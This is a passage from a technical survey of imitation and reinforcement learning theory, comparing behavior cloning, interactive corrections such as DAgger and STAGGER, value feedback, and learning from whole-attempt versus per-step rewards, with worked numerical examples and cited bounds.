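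Suppose the delivery robot, which earns a point per step for 100 steps, always loses five points when it takes a wrong turn before the expert can bring it back. With an error rate of 0.001 on its own states, it loses at most 100 × 0.001 × 5 = 0.5 points. At the same error rate, it lost 4.9 points when its first error stopped it from earning any more points.

The sum is over states that the learner reaches, so the labels must come from those states. A low error rate on the expert's states would not limit the sum.

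### Counting attempts

If the expert labels every state in n attempts, the learner's error rate on its own states falls to order log|Π|/n. Multiplying by μH gives regret of order μH·log|Π|/n, the guarantee Foster and colleagues state for DAgger with a deterministic expert. Their guarantee for behavior cloning is of order R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations.

By this count, corrections are better only if μ is below R/H. In the running example, R/H is 0.01. Even if every mistake loses so little reward that μ = 0.05, μH is 5 while R is 1, so the guarantee for DAgger is five times weaker than the one for cloning. When the expert earns a point at every step, R/H is 1, so corrections are better only if a wrong action loses less than one point.

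Li and Zhang show that part of this disadvantage comes from the analysis. They study a variant of DAgger called TRAGGER, which also labels every state of each attempt but judges a policy on whole trajectories. Its regret is at most 2R·(log|Π| + 2·log(1/δ))/n, whatever the value of μ. This bound matches cloning's up to a constant but doesn't improve on it.

No interactive method can do better in general when parameters are shared. The rare room example from the previous section shows this, even though μ is only 1 there.

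Foster and colleagues also prove an exception to this result. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, DAgger needs fewer attempts than cloning by a factor of about R/μ. Their refined bound for DAgger adds up the logarithm of the number of policies available at each step. With a separate table for each of the 100 steps, the total is 100 × 50 = 5,000, which equals the log|Π| in cloning's bound. With one shared table, the total is still 5,000 but log|Π| is only 50, so DAgger's advantage disappears. DAgger also has no advantage on Rajaraman and colleagues' task with dead ends, where a wrong action can lose all the reward and R/μ is therefore about 1.

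Another exception is when the expert makes occasional slips, which cloning handles badly on long tasks. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the number of corrected attempts need not grow with the horizon if the good policy is deterministic and the slips are rare enough and not too concentrated on one wrong action.

Recoverability can also help cloning, even without corrections. For experts who act at random and tasks that give a reward at every step, Foster and colleagues' general bound on regret is of order H·√(log|Π|/n). If a closely related measure of recoverability is 1, the main term becomes √(H·log|Π|/n), which is ten times smaller at H = 100.

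### Counting labels

The comparison changes if we count the actions the expert has to supply. A demonstration of 100 steps requires 100 actions, even if the learner learns nothing new from most of them. In the rare room, for example, the expert presses the same button at every step, so one correction would give the learner the same information as the whole demonstration. The two methods need about the same number of attempts to find the room, but corrections require a hundredth as many actions from the expert.

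In each round of Li and Zhang's algorithm STAGGER, the learner makes a complete attempt, picks one of its steps at random and asks the expert for the right action in that state only. It then updates its policy and starts again. After N rounds, it has made N attempts and received N labels.

The proof is easiest to follow if every policy in the class is deterministic. The learner begins with the full class. At each step of an attempt, it follows a policy drawn at random from those that remain. When it receives a label, it discards every policy whose action in that state differs from the label.

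Suppose a fraction p of the remaining policies agree with the expert in some state. The learner errs there with probability 1 − p, and a label there eliminates the same fraction, 1 − p, of the remaining policies. The learner is therefore most likely to err in the states where a label is most informative.

The expert's own policy is never eliminated, so at least one policy always remains in the class. The total of −log p over all labels is therefore at most log|Π|, which is 50 in the running example. Since 1 − p is never larger than −log p, the learner's error probabilities at the labelled states add up to at most 50, however many rounds there are. The full proof adds 2·log(1/δ), or 9.2, to allow for unrepresentative samples.

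Averaged over N rounds, the probability of an error at a random step is then at most 59.2/N. An attempt has H steps, and each error costs at most μ, so the regret is at most

μH·(log|Π| + 2·log(1/δ))/N.

This guarantee applies to a learner that keeps the policies from all N rounds and picks one at random at the start of each new attempt. It also assumes a deterministic expert, realizability, and a learner that can keep track of every policy in the class. No computer can do this for 5 × 10²¹ policies, so Li and Zhang retrain a neural network in their experiments instead.

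### What a correction may cost

With μ = 0.05, the bound gives 0.05 × 100 × 59.2/0.1, or about 3,000 labels. That is about 1/150 of the 440,000 expert actions in the cloning guarantee, but the ratio is misleading because the cloning bound includes a factor of 8, compared with 1 in STAGGER's.

It is fairer to drop the constants and failure probabilities from every bound:

| Method | Labelled states | Demonstrations | Learner's attempts |
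|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 50,000 | 500 | 0 |
| DAgger, general bound | 250,000 | 0 | 2,500 |
| TRAGGER | 50,000 | 0 | 500 |
| STAGGER | 2,500 | 0 | 2,500 |

STAGGER needs μ/R times as many labels as cloning, which is a twentieth here. Its bound on the number of attempts is the same as DAgger's general bound, so labelling the other 99 states of each attempt does not improve that guarantee.

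STAGGER reduces only the number of labels. It still has to run a complete attempt for each label, which here means 2,500 attempts of 100 steps, many by policies that do not yet work. Li and Zhang assume that running these attempts is no burden. The burden is small in a simulator, but for a physical robot, or an agent that changes real files, it may be greater than the burden of labelling.

A correction may also take more effort than a demonstrated action. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) notes that a robot can start to oscillate when control switches back and forth between it and its expert, which makes it hard for the expert to give good corrections. The ratio C from the first section accounts for this extra effort. For a target regret of ε, cloning needs about RH·log|Π|/ε demonstrated actions, while STAGGER takes as much effort as about C·μH·log|Π|/ε demonstrated actions. Corrections therefore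 take less total effort as long as C is below about R/μ.

In the running example, the limit is 20. If the expert takes five seconds per step in a demonstration, a correction can take up to about 100 seconds before the advantage is gone. If one mistake can lose half the reward, the limit is 2, and a correction can take only 10 seconds. If one mistake can irreversibly lose all the reward, the limit is 1, and these bounds imply that corrections never save labels. A later section covers measured times for people.

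### Starting with demonstrations

An untrained learner makes poor use of corrections because most of its attempts go wrong in the first few steps. Li and Zhang's second algorithm, WARM-STAGGER, therefore begins with demonstrations. It discards every policy that disagrees with them, then runs STAGGER on the remaining policies.

Its regret is at most of the order of the smaller of two bounds, one based on the demonstrations and one on the corrections, so a designer does not need to know μ in advance to choose between them. But the demonstration bound can be weaker than the usual cloning bound, because the learner may act on a different policy at each step, which in the worst case multiplies log|Π| by H. Li and Zhang suspect that a better proof would remove this factor of H.

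They also construct a task on which the mixture is far better than either kind of feedback alone. An agent walks along the edge of a cliff. The right action usually keeps it on the edge but occasionally leads to a safe slope. Any wrong action on the edge sends it over the cliff, where it can earn no more reward. A wrong action on the slope sends it to a rest area, and only one action leads out. The expert never makes a mistake and so never visits the rest area.

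Take a horizon of 1,000, with 200 states on the edge, 32,000 on the slope and 10,000 possible actions. The learner is a lookup table that guesses at random in any state without a label. Li and Zhang's theorem then gives the following results, each with a probability of at least one half:

| Feedback | What the expert supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | just under 200 demonstrations (200,000 actions) | loses at least half the reward |
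| Corrections only | up to 16,600 corrections | loses at least half the reward |
| Both | 2 demonstrations (2,000 actions) and at most 3 corrections | matches the expert |

Demonstrations quickly cover the edge but not the slope. The expert visits the slope only about eight times per attempt, so 200 demonstrations show at most 5% of the slope's states. The cloned agent soon reaches a slope state it has not seen, guesses wrong and ends up in the rest area. It has no example of how to leave, so it stays there until the attempt ends.

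With corrections only, the agent falls off the cliff almost immediately, because it has a one-in-10,000 chance of guessing the right action. It then spends nearly all the steps in its attempt at the bottom, where no action helps. The step it picks at random for a label is almost always one of these, so the chance that a round labels a new state on the edge is at most 0.2%.

Two demonstrations are enough to teach the agent the whole edge. It then stays safe until it makes a mistake on the slope, after which it spends most of the attempt in the rest area. Each random label now has a more than 40% chance of falling there. A single correction teaches the agent how to leave, and from then on its mistakes on the slope do it no harm.

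Li and Zhang also simulated a smaller version with 1,000 slope states and a horizon of 100. Cloning still did badly when the demonstrations covered 80% of the slope, because they never included the rest area. The mixture worked well with 800 demonstrated actions. With only 200, the agent did not yet know all of the edge and had to learn the remainder by falling off.

The size of the advantage depends on using a lookup table. A neural network might learn the right action for the whole slope from a few examples, so demonstrations alone could be enough.

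### Tests on simulated robots

Li and Zhang tested the algorithms on four simulated robots: Ant, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2D. These tasks come from MuJoCo, a standard set of problems in controlling moving bodies. Each attempt lasted up to 1,000 steps. The expert was a trained neural network, and the learner was a network of the same design. Li and Zhang repeated each experiment with ten random starting points.

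The budget was 400 units for Hopper and Ant and 1,200 for the other two, and each demonstrated action used one unit. WARM-STAGGER used an eighth, a quarter or half of the budget for demonstrations.

When a correction used as much of the budget as a demonstrated action (C = 1), STAGGER achieved higher rewards than cloning for the same budget. WARM-STAGGER was about as good as STAGGER, and better on Ant. When a correction used twice as much (C = 2), WARM-STAGGER did better than STAGGER or cloning alone on all four tasks, if it used a suitable share of the budget on demonstrations.

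The budgets were very small for cloning. A full demonstration has 1,000 steps, so 400 actions are less than half of one demonstration, and 1,200 are little more than one. The cloned policies were therefore trained on hardly any variety in how an attempt can go. Li and Zhang found the same pattern with budgets of 2,000 and 4,000, but even these cover only two to four demonstrations. The experiments support using corrections when labels are scarce, but they are weaker evidence about projects that can collect hundreds of demonstrations.

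Another comparison tested whether it matters how the labels are spread across attempts. TRAGGER, which labels every state of an attempt, did worse than STAGGER with the same number of labels, and in many cases worse than cloning. Its early attempts went badly, and the expert had to label them to the end. The difference was smaller for Hopper and Walker2D, where an attempt stops when the robot falls over, so fewer labels are wasted. As a compromise, Li and Zhang suggest labelling a batch of states, such as 50, from each attempt.

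The cost ratios of 1 and 2 were assumptions, because the expert was a network, which needs no extra effort to correct a learner. The theorems cover only discrete actions, while the robots' actions are continuous.

Zhang, Gai and colleagues found no such advantage in language models when the learner could represent the expert's policy (*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, 2026). They trained models on arithmetic puzzles and mathematics problems, using an expert made from the same base model by reinforcement learning. Training on the expert's answers was enough to match its accuracy, and feedback on the learner's own answers improved neither accuracy nor training speed. They did not compare the methods by the number of labelled steps, so their result does not rule out the saving that Li and Zhang measured. It does suggest that when an expert model can easily produce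 plenty of demonstrations, corrections are more useful for learners that cannot copy the expert. Viano, Moulin and colleagues prove that such a learner can still succeed with corrections if it can represent how much reward the expert would earn after each action (*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, 2026).

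## When the learner cannot copy the expert exactly

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy, but in practice it often doesn't. A small model trained on a large model's output may lack the capacity to reproduce it. The expert may also use information that the learner never receives. If a driver brakes on hearing a siren, a car with cameras but no microphone records the braking without the siren that caused it, and more demonstrations will not help it predict when the driver will brake.

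An expert's arbitrary habits cause similar trouble. Programmers name variables according to taste, and a model that has to predict every name needs a much larger policy class than one that only has to write working code.

The *approximation error* is the difference between the expert and the best policy in the class. More demonstrations do not reduce it.

### Two measures of approximation error

Foster and colleagues show that the effect of the horizon depends on how we measure this error. Suppose the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on 0.1% of the states that the expert visits. If cloning minimizes the number of disagreements, its regret is at most of order RH × (log|Π|/n + 0.001), and this bound is tight in general. With R = 1 and H = 100, the approximation error alone contributes 0.1. At H = 1,000 it contributes 1, which is the entire reward, and unlimited demonstrations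 would not reduce it.

The factor of H disappears if we compare whole trajectories using *chi-squared divergence*. For each trajectory, we take the difference between its probabilities under the expert and the learner, square it, and divide by the learner's probability, then sum the results over all trajectories. If this divergence equals ε for the best policy in the class, cloning with log loss has regret of order R × (log|Π|/n + ε).

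Long tasks can still be hard for a small model, because the divergence itself can grow with the horizon H. Suppose the expert always produces the same sequence, and the learner has a 0.1% chance of error at each step. The learner reproduces a 100-step sequence 90% of the time and a 1,000-step sequence 37% of the time, and the divergence rises from 0.11 to 1.7. The bound no longer contains H explicitly, but it still depends on H through the divergence.

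Chi-squared divergence is also very strict. It is infinite if the learner gives zero probability to anything the expert does, even if the expert does it only once in a million attempts.

### How log loss can select a worse policy

*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* measures approximation error with squared Hellinger distance, which never becomes infinite. It shows that when cloning uses log loss, the cloned policy's squared distance from the expert can be about H times that of the best policy in the class, even with unlimited data.

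For example, suppose the class contains only two policies, a specialist and a generalist. The specialist copies the expert perfectly on 999 tasks out of 1,000. On the remaining task, it gives each of the expert's 100 actions a probability of 1%. The generalist reproduces the expert's whole sequence of actions 65% of the time on every task. If R = 1, the specialist loses at most 0.001 on average, while the generalist can lose 0.35.

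The generalist nevertheless has the lower log loss. The specialist's loss on the rare task is 100 × log 100, or about 460, which averages 0.46 over all tasks, compared with 0.43 for the generalist. If the tasks had 1,000 steps, the specialist's average would be 4.6, and even a policy that reproduced the expert only 2% of the time would have a lower log loss.

The *ρ-estimator* avoids this by limiting how much a single demonstration can count. It compares policies in pairs, and a policy can gain or lose at most one point on each demonstration. Over 1,000 typical demonstrations, the specialist would gain about 0.11 points on each of 999 and lose one point on the other, so it would win easily. With this method, the learned policy's squared distance is at most a constant times the best policy's, plus the usual error from limited data. However, comparing every pair of policies in a large class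 is impractical.

Developers can still use it to choose among a few policies, each trained with log loss on a separate part of the data. This protects against an unlucky sample in which rare tasks appear too often, but does not remove the factor of H. If the expert is a model whose probabilities are available, developers can also mix a tiny share of the expert's probabilities into the learner's during training. This prevents infinite losses, but also leaves a factor of about H.

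The paper proves that every method based on adding up a separate loss for each step has this problem in the worst case. It also proves that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant for one simple family of language models.

It is unclear how much the worst case matters in practice. In the proof about step-by-step losses, the best policy's squared distance from the expert is 2^(−H) over H steps. At 100 steps this is about 10⁻³⁰, so multiplying it by 100 makes no practical difference. The specialist is also an extreme case, because it stays wrong for 100 steps in a row. A language model that can see the earlier steps of a demonstration would probably adjust its predictions.

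### Continuous actions

Exact copying also fails when actions are continuous, even if the policy class contains the expert. A learner that steers at 12.31 degrees when the expert steers at 12.30 counts as disagreeing. The probability of at least one disagreement is then close to 1, so Foster and colleagues' bound is uninformative. How well the learner performs depends instead on whether small errors stay small.

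*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that, on some specially constructed tasks, the learner's error during an attempt of H steps is larger than its error on the expert's data by a factor of at least order 1.05^H, until the error reaches a fixed limit. The value of 1.05^H is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The physical systems in these tasks are stable, so the effect of a push fades exponentially, whether the expert is in control or nobody intervenes.

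The learner faces one of two systems and cannot tell which. After the opening move, the expert never drifts sideways, so the demonstrations look the same in both. The learner does drift, because it copies the opening move imperfectly. In one system, copying the expert's visible behavior also cancels an effect that would otherwise damp the drift.

In one version of the construction, each step multiplies the drift by 1.4 + a in the first system and by −0.9 + a in the second, where a is the strength of the learner's reaction to drift. The drift shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so a must be between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, and no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, lets the drift grow by 15% per step in either system.

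The learner could identify which of the two systems it is in from a single correction in a state with sideways drift, because the expert pushes in opposite directions in the two systems. Without such a correction, the lower bound applies to every method that learns from demonstrations and produces a smooth policy whose randomness, if any, is the same in every state.

Certain more complicated policies avoid this problem. With *action chunking*, a robot carries out a short sequence of actions without reacting to what happens. On a stable system, this gives small deviations time to fade. *Diffusion policies*, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, can be more random in some states than in others.

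Simchowitz and colleagues tested these methods on their difficult system. With ordinary cloning, error in actual attempts rose during training even though error on held-out demonstrations fell. Diffusion policies did better, and executing chunks of four or eight actions improved them further. Random actions caused larger errors at first but eventually did better than the learned policies, because the system damped each random push.

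More varied demonstrations can also help. If the expert's states are spread widely enough, for instance because someone adds small random disturbances, ordinary cloning multiplies the error by a factor that grows only in proportion to H. But if the system is unstable when left alone, no method that uses only demonstrations can avoid exponential growth in the worst case.

These are worst cases because the tasks hide exactly the information the learner needs. Cloning handled longer horizons well in Walker2d, even though that task has continuous actions.

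### Repairing a move instead of copying it

Corrections can also let a learner avoid copying behavior that is complicated but unimportant. Foster and colleagues give an example with only two steps, so it does not depend on errors compounding over a long horizon.

Suppose an agent faces 1,000 doors. Half of them lead to a room where any button earns the reward. The other half lead to a room with two buttons, only one of which earns the reward. The expert always picks a door at random from the first half, so demonstrations never show the room where the choice of button matters.

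The learner's policy class contains every policy that chooses evenly among some set of 500 doors. To do well from demonstrations alone, the learner must work out which doors the expert uses, and each demonstration reveals at most one new one. If the learner keeps every door it has seen and picks the rest of its 500 at random, it needs about 690 demonstrations to reduce its expected regret to 0.1.

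With corrections, the learner can open doors at random. Half of its attempts lead to the room with two buttons, where the expert shows it the right one. Seven attempts give it a better than 99% chance of reaching that room at least once. Once it knows the right button, the learner earns the reward whichever door it opens, so its regret is zero even though it still opens the "wrong" door half the time.

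The large gap depends on a restriction that few real systems have. The lower bound applies only to learners whose final policy must belong to the class, which means they must choose among 500 doors. A learner that could always open the same door would need one demonstration, since any door the expert uses leads to the reward. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated example would rule out such shortcuts, but they do not construct one, and they call the example they give "somewhat contrived".

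### Saying how much each action loses

In an ordinary correction, the expert identifies the right action but not how bad the others are. With *value feedback*, the expert instead says how much reward each possible action would lose if the expert took over afterwards. Ross and Bagnell's 2014 AggreVaTe algorithm collects this feedback on the states the learner visits.

The regret formula in the previous section adds up the reward lost at each step, whereas DAgger tries to minimize the number of disagreements with the expert. Both goals lead to the same policy if the learner can copy the expert exactly, but a learner with limited capacity may have to choose which mistakes to fix.

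For example, suppose the software agent from the previous section edits the wrong file in 10% of attempts and submits an unfinished patch in 1%. As before, the wrong edit lowers its chance of success by 0.02 and the early submission lowers it by 0.9. If the agent can learn to avoid only one of these mistakes, counting disagreements favors fixing the wrong edits. That would raise its average chance of success by 0.002, while fixing the early submissions would raise it by 0.009.

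Earlier theory proved only that AggreVaTe was no worse than methods such as DAgger. Foster and colleagues construct a case where it is much better by changing the second room in their example to have 1,000 buttons, of which 500 work. The expert presses a working button at random. With value feedback, the learner finds all the working buttons in one visit, while each correction shows it only one. A learner that must choose evenly among 500 buttons therefore needs a number of corrections proportional to the number of buttons.

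Adding values to the demonstrations would not help, because the expert never enters this room. But as before, the example assumes that the learner cannot keep pressing one button. If it could, it would need only one ordinary correction.

Value feedback is also harder for the expert to give, because it requires judging the consequences of actions nobody has taken. A programmer may know that the next step is to run the tests but not know how much each alternative would reduce the chance of success.

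Interaction may also help even when the expert is easy to copy, because the learner can deliberately visit a state where the expert's answer is especially informative. Foster and colleagues take a task like the rare room described earlier and add a side door from the ordinary room to a place where the expert would press the same button as in the rare room.

A learner that goes through the side door and asks the expert almost always gets the answer on its first attempt. DAgger never uses the door because no policy in its class does, so its regret remains of order H/n, like that of cloning. To do better than DAgger in this way, a learner must know in advance that the side door leads somewhere useful, which it may not know in real tasks.

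### Learning the expert's values

The learner that Viano and colleagues study only has to represent the expert's *value function*, the Qₜ in the regret formula. The expert gives ordinary corrections, whereas in AggreVaTe it reports Qₜ values. The learner sees no rewards.

Values can be much simpler than actions. Suppose an expert passes obstacles on the left or right depending on the pattern of the floor tiles, and both sides are equally good. A robot has to recognize the pattern to copy the expert, but it can earn the same reward just by knowing that both sides have the same value. Viano and colleagues construct a family of tasks like this where irrelevant details influence the expert. Any policy class that covers all the experts must be exponentially large, while one value class with two parameters works for the whole family.

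Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), learns one step of the task at a time:

1. To learn step h, it runs the policy it has already learned for the earlier steps and asks the expert for the right action in the state it reaches. It repeats this over many attempts.
2. It searches its class for the value function under which the expert's actions look best compared with the learner's.
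3. It makes the learner more likely to choose actions with a high value under that function.
4. It repeats the search and the update many times, averages the resulting policies, and moves on to step h + 1.

The algorithm does not need to identify the true value function. The true function is in the class, so if no function in the class makes the expert's actions look much better than the learner's, the true one doesn't either. The learner therefore loses little reward at that step, and the regret formula adds up these small losses. The algorithm learns the steps in order, which keeps the earlier policy fixed, so the states at step h do not change while the learner learns to act in them.

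The guarantee requires a very large number of queries, of order

H⁵R⁴·log(A)·log(|Q|/δ)/ε⁴,

ignoring smaller logarithmic factors. Here A is the number of actions, |Q| is the number of value functions in the class and ε is the target regret. In the running example, H⁵R⁴/ε⁴ is 10¹⁴, even before the logarithms. Doubling the horizon multiplies the bound by 32, and halving the target regret multiplies it by 16.

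A variant, OVI+, reuses the expert's labels and reduces the main factor to H³R²/ε², or 10⁸ in the running example. But its bound on the number of attempts the learner makes still grows as H⁵/ε⁴. Viano and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm can improve on both figures. They also give no guarantee for a class that contains only an approximation of the expert's values.

They do prove that interaction is necessary in general. In their lower bound, the task has two steps and many possible starting states, and the value class contains only two functions. The expert's choices are arbitrary, and an offline learner needs demonstrations in proportion to the number of states divided by the target regret. OVI needs only one query, in a state that the expert never visits. This result is stronger than Foster and colleagues' door example because it applies to every method that uses only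 demonstrations, whatever kind of policy the method produces.

Offline learning from values can still work if the expert is optimal and its demonstrations cover the relevant states well. But knowing the reward function is not enough, even with interaction, because a learner may know, for example, which room contains the reward but not which door leads there.

Viano and colleagues also tested the idea with neural networks on four standard control tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. The expert network had two hidden layers of 64 units each, and the learners had between 2 and 64 units per layer. Cloning used ten demonstrations, while DAgger and OVI used ten rounds of corrections. The researchers repeated each experiment with 50 random seeds.

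Cloning and DAgger did well on all four tasks with 64 units per layer, but both got worse as the learner shrank. OVI did better than either at every size and still performed well with two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method based on values, generally deteriorated faster than OVI, which suggests that OVI's advantage came from combining values with interaction.

This is better evidence of a practical benefit than the constructed examples, because nobody designed these tasks to show a difference between the methods. It also suggests that easy tasks need far fewer queries than the bound, although the experiments used a simplified version of OVI with one policy for all steps. The tasks are small, and Viano and colleagues leave open whether the method can help train a small language model to imitate a larger one.

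## Scores for whole attempts and for single steps

A learner that copies an expert aims only to match it. Rewards remove this limit, because a supervisor can recognize a good result without knowing how to produce one. Jia and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which reached superhuman strength at the board game Go by maximizing a simple reward. The results in this section therefore measure regret against the best policy, not against the expert.

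The disadvantage is that a score does not identify a better action. If a software agent's patch fails after 80 steps, an outcome reward shows that something went wrong but not where. The agent may have misread the bug report at step 3 or broken a working function at step 60. The problem of how to divide one score among all the decisions that led to it is called the *credit assignment problem*. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, credits the computer scientist Marvin Minsky with recognizing its importance in 1961.

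With a score for each step, a learner can largely tell which steps were good, but the supervisor has to judge all H steps of an attempt instead of one result. Whether this is worth the effort depends on how much the learner can work out from scores for whole attempts.

### What the data must cover

If the learner has a fixed set of recorded attempts and cannot make new ones, it can learn only about actions that appear in the recordings. Theorists measure how well the data covers a good policy by comparing how often the policy would do something with how often it happens in the data.

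To measure *trajectory coverage*, we divide the probability of each trajectory, or complete attempt, under the good policy by its probability in the data, and take the largest ratio. To measure *state-action coverage*, we do the same for each action in each state. A small ratio means good coverage. We call the state-action ratio K.

For example, a delivery robot might pass 100 junctions in a row and turn left or right at each. Both turns lead to the next junction, but one is faster. If the recorded robot turned at random, it made the faster turn half the time at every junction, so K = 2. But it took the fastest complete route with probability 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, so the trajectory ratio is about 10³⁰.

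With step rewards, a small K is enough. The learner can compare left and right at each junction and then combine the best turns from different attempts, even if no single attempt contains them all. Jia and colleagues prove that the learner doesn't need to see the whole route in one attempt even when each attempt gets only a total score.

### Recovering step rewards from totals

Their method works as follows:

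1. Split the recorded attempts into two halves.
2. On the first half, search for a rule that assigns a reward to every state and action, so that the rewards along each attempt add up as closely as possible to its recorded total.
3. Use this rule to fill in the missing step rewards in the second half.
4. Give the completed data to any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

For instance, attempts that turned left at junction 7 might score slightly higher on average than those that turned right. The other turns were random, so their effects even out, and the rule credits the difference to the left turn.

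The rule can match a route's total even if it overrates the first half and underrates the second half by the same amount. This is harmless if it happens on every route, because the rule still ranks the routes correctly. If the rule overrates only some of the ways to reach junction 50, other attempts will reach the junction differently and then continue in the same way, and the rule cannot match the totals of both groups.

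States with large hidden errors must therefore be rare in the data, and a new policy can visit them at most K times as often. When the total reward is at most 1, Jia and colleagues show that the rule misjudges any policy's expected reward by at most the order of

H^(3/2)·√(K·log(M/δ)/n),

where M is the number of rules the learner considers, n is the number of attempts and δ is the failure probability. The number of attempts needed for a regret of ε thus grows as H³/ε². With K = 2, log M = 50 and the other values from the running example, this comes to about 10 billion attempts, ignoring constants. The figure is useless as a budget, but it is tiny beside 10³⁰, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 8 instead of squaring it.

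The simplest version of the method needs good coverage of every policy in the class. Algorithms that assume the worst about whatever the data leave uncertain need good coverage of only the best policy. Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome rewards do worse in practice, the cause is probably the algorithms rather than a lack of information in the scores.

This conclusion is weaker for language-model agents. The cancellation argument depends on different attempts passing through the same state, but a language model's state is its whole history, so two attempts that diverge never reach the same state again. Jia and colleagues note that state-action coverage is therefore essentially the same as trajectory coverage for models that choose one token at a time. If the robot's state included all its earlier turns, K would rise from 2 to about 10³⁰. Emadi likewise argues that the result does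 not extend to long chains of reasoning, because the coverage ratio grows exponentially with their length.

However, a trained language model does not start from random behavior. If it succeeds in one attempt in ten and its environment contains no randomness, a policy that reproduced only the successful attempts would have a trajectory ratio of 10, whether those attempts took 20 steps or 2,000. The starting model's success rate may therefore matter more than the horizon.

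### The price of a single total

Ren and Xie also study fixed data, but they let each step earn up to one point. Their lower bound from the first section, on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts, holds even when K is at most 2 and every action has a predictable result. Their algorithm fits the step rewards and the policy together and needs on the order of K·H⁴/ε² attempts. The corresponding lower bound for step rewards is H³/ε². In the worst case, replacing step rewards with a single total for the attempt multiplies the number of attempts needed by up to H, or the regret by up to √H for the same number of attempts.

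A simple task shows why the extra attempts are needed. Suppose the learner presses one of two buttons at each of 100 steps. One button earns a point 60% of the time and the other 40%, so random pressing earns 50 points on average and the best policy earns 60. To find the better button at step 7, the learner compares the attempts in which it pressed each one and looks for a difference of 0.2 points in their average scores.

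With step rewards, the only noise comes from that one press, so about 100 attempts are enough to measure the difference to within about 0.1 points. With an exact total, the other 99 steps add noise, and the same precision takes about 10,000 attempts. If a reviewer instead gives every attempt either 0 or 100, with 100 more likely for better attempts so that the average is right, the total itself is noisy and the learner needs about a million attempts. Ren and Xie's theorem allows for scores this noisy, and their H⁴/ε² also gives a million attempts for a regret of 10 points.

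The ratio is larger than H on this task because its step rewards are unusually informative. On tasks where actions have unpredictable results, learning from step rewards takes more attempts too.

Chen and colleagues let the learner collect its own attempts, again with a total reward of at most 1. *Coverability* then replaces K. It is the best ratio that any single data set could achieve for all the policies under consideration. Their algorithm finds the most optimistic explanation that still fits the scores so far and follows the policy it implies. If the optimism is justified, the policy is good; otherwise the new scores rule that explanation out. To find out which part of the policy was wrong, the learner also makes attempts where it follows the policy for only the first h steps and then switches to a default policy.

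Learning from whole-attempt scores takes on the order of H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by the coverability and the complexity of the learner's classes. A comparable method with step rewards needs about H times fewer attempts. With whole-attempt scores, the learner has to choose its reward rule and its plan together. If it fits the rule first and then explores, it can keep repeating attempts that never expose the rule's errors, no matter how many it makes.

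Chen and colleagues also construct a two-step task that takes exponentially more attempts to learn from the total reward than from a reward for each step. The rewards depend on d features of the learner's actions. With step rewards, about d²/ε² attempts are enough. With only the sum, the number grows exponentially with d, because the task becomes as hard as a known problem. In that problem, almost every action earns the same reward, and the reward rises only close to the best action. This is compatible with their positive result, which requires good coverability. Step rewards make the two-step task easy because the reward at each step follows a simple formula, not because of coverability.

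### When every step must succeed

All these results assume that the score is a sum, unlike the all-or-nothing score of the lock with 20 switches. Ren and Xie's result for that lock comes from a general bound. With H switches, any method that learns from n random attempts has an expected regret of at least

¼·(1 − n·2^(1−H))

on some version of the task. At H = 100, the regret stays above 1/8 until n reaches about 3 × 10²⁹, although K is only 2.

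Changing one switch affects the score only if the other 99 are already right, which happens in one in 2⁹⁹ random attempts. The rest score zero either way, so they give almost no information about any particular switch.

Learning from outcomes alone is much easier for an agent that is already competent. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, 37% of its 100-step attempts succeed. Suppose it makes one particular mistake at step 7 in 1% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, about ten contain this mistake, and all ten fail. If the action were harmless, the chance of all ten failing would be only about 1%, so the outcomes alone are good evidence that the action is a mistake. Ren and Xie's general theory is consistent with this. They define a coefficient for how well differences in step rewards show up in the outcomes, and prove that the number of attempts needed is polynomial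 in H when this coefficient and a related one are small.

Adding up step rewards makes the feedback more informative but also changes the goal. The agent above gets 99 steps right on average, so its total score is almost perfect, but it fails 63% of its attempts. In a small test on grade-school mathematics problems, Emadi found that 8 of 50 solutions by a language model had at least 80% of their steps right but a wrong final answer.

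Rewarding only flawless attempts gives a weak agent little to learn from. In a 100-step task where each step is right 95% of the time, improving one step helps only when the other 99 succeed, which happens in 0.6% of attempts. Emadi therefore suggests rewarding the number of correct steps at first, then gradually giving more weight to flawless attempts as the agent improves.

The following table compares the theoretical results, leaving out constants and the complexity of the learner's classes.

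| Data | Score | Attempts for a regret of ε |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Sum, at most 1 | K·H³/ε² are enough |
| Fixed | Sum, up to one point per step | K·H⁴/ε² are enough, and H⁴/ε² can be necessary |
| Fixed | 1 if every step succeeds, otherwise 0 | about 2^H can be necessary |
| Collected by exploring | Sum, at most 1 | coverability × H³/ε² are enough |
| Collected by exploring, two steps | Sum, at most 1, with d features | exponentially many in d can be necessary |

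If we divide Ren and Xie's rewards by H so that the total is at most 1, their K·H⁴/ε² becomes K·H²/ε². This is smaller than Jia and colleagues' K·H³/ε², but the two results are compatible because each step is now worth at most 1/H, whereas Jia and colleagues allow a single step to decide the whole score.

### Checking every few steps

A supervisor can also compromise by checking the work at intervals, for example by running the tests after every ten edits. Emadi calculates how often such checks are necessary, using a model in which each step makes the evidence of earlier steps less clear.

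Suppose an agent is either on track or off track, and has a 2.5% chance of switching at each step. If it starts on track, it has a 50.3% chance of being on track 100 steps later. If it starts off track, the chance is 49.7%. The final result is therefore almost useless for judging the first step.

The *contraction coefficient*, λ, is the largest fraction of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive one further step. In this example it is 0.95², or about 0.9. Emadi proves that telling from final outcomes whether step t was good takes at least about

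1/(λ^(H−t)·Δ²)

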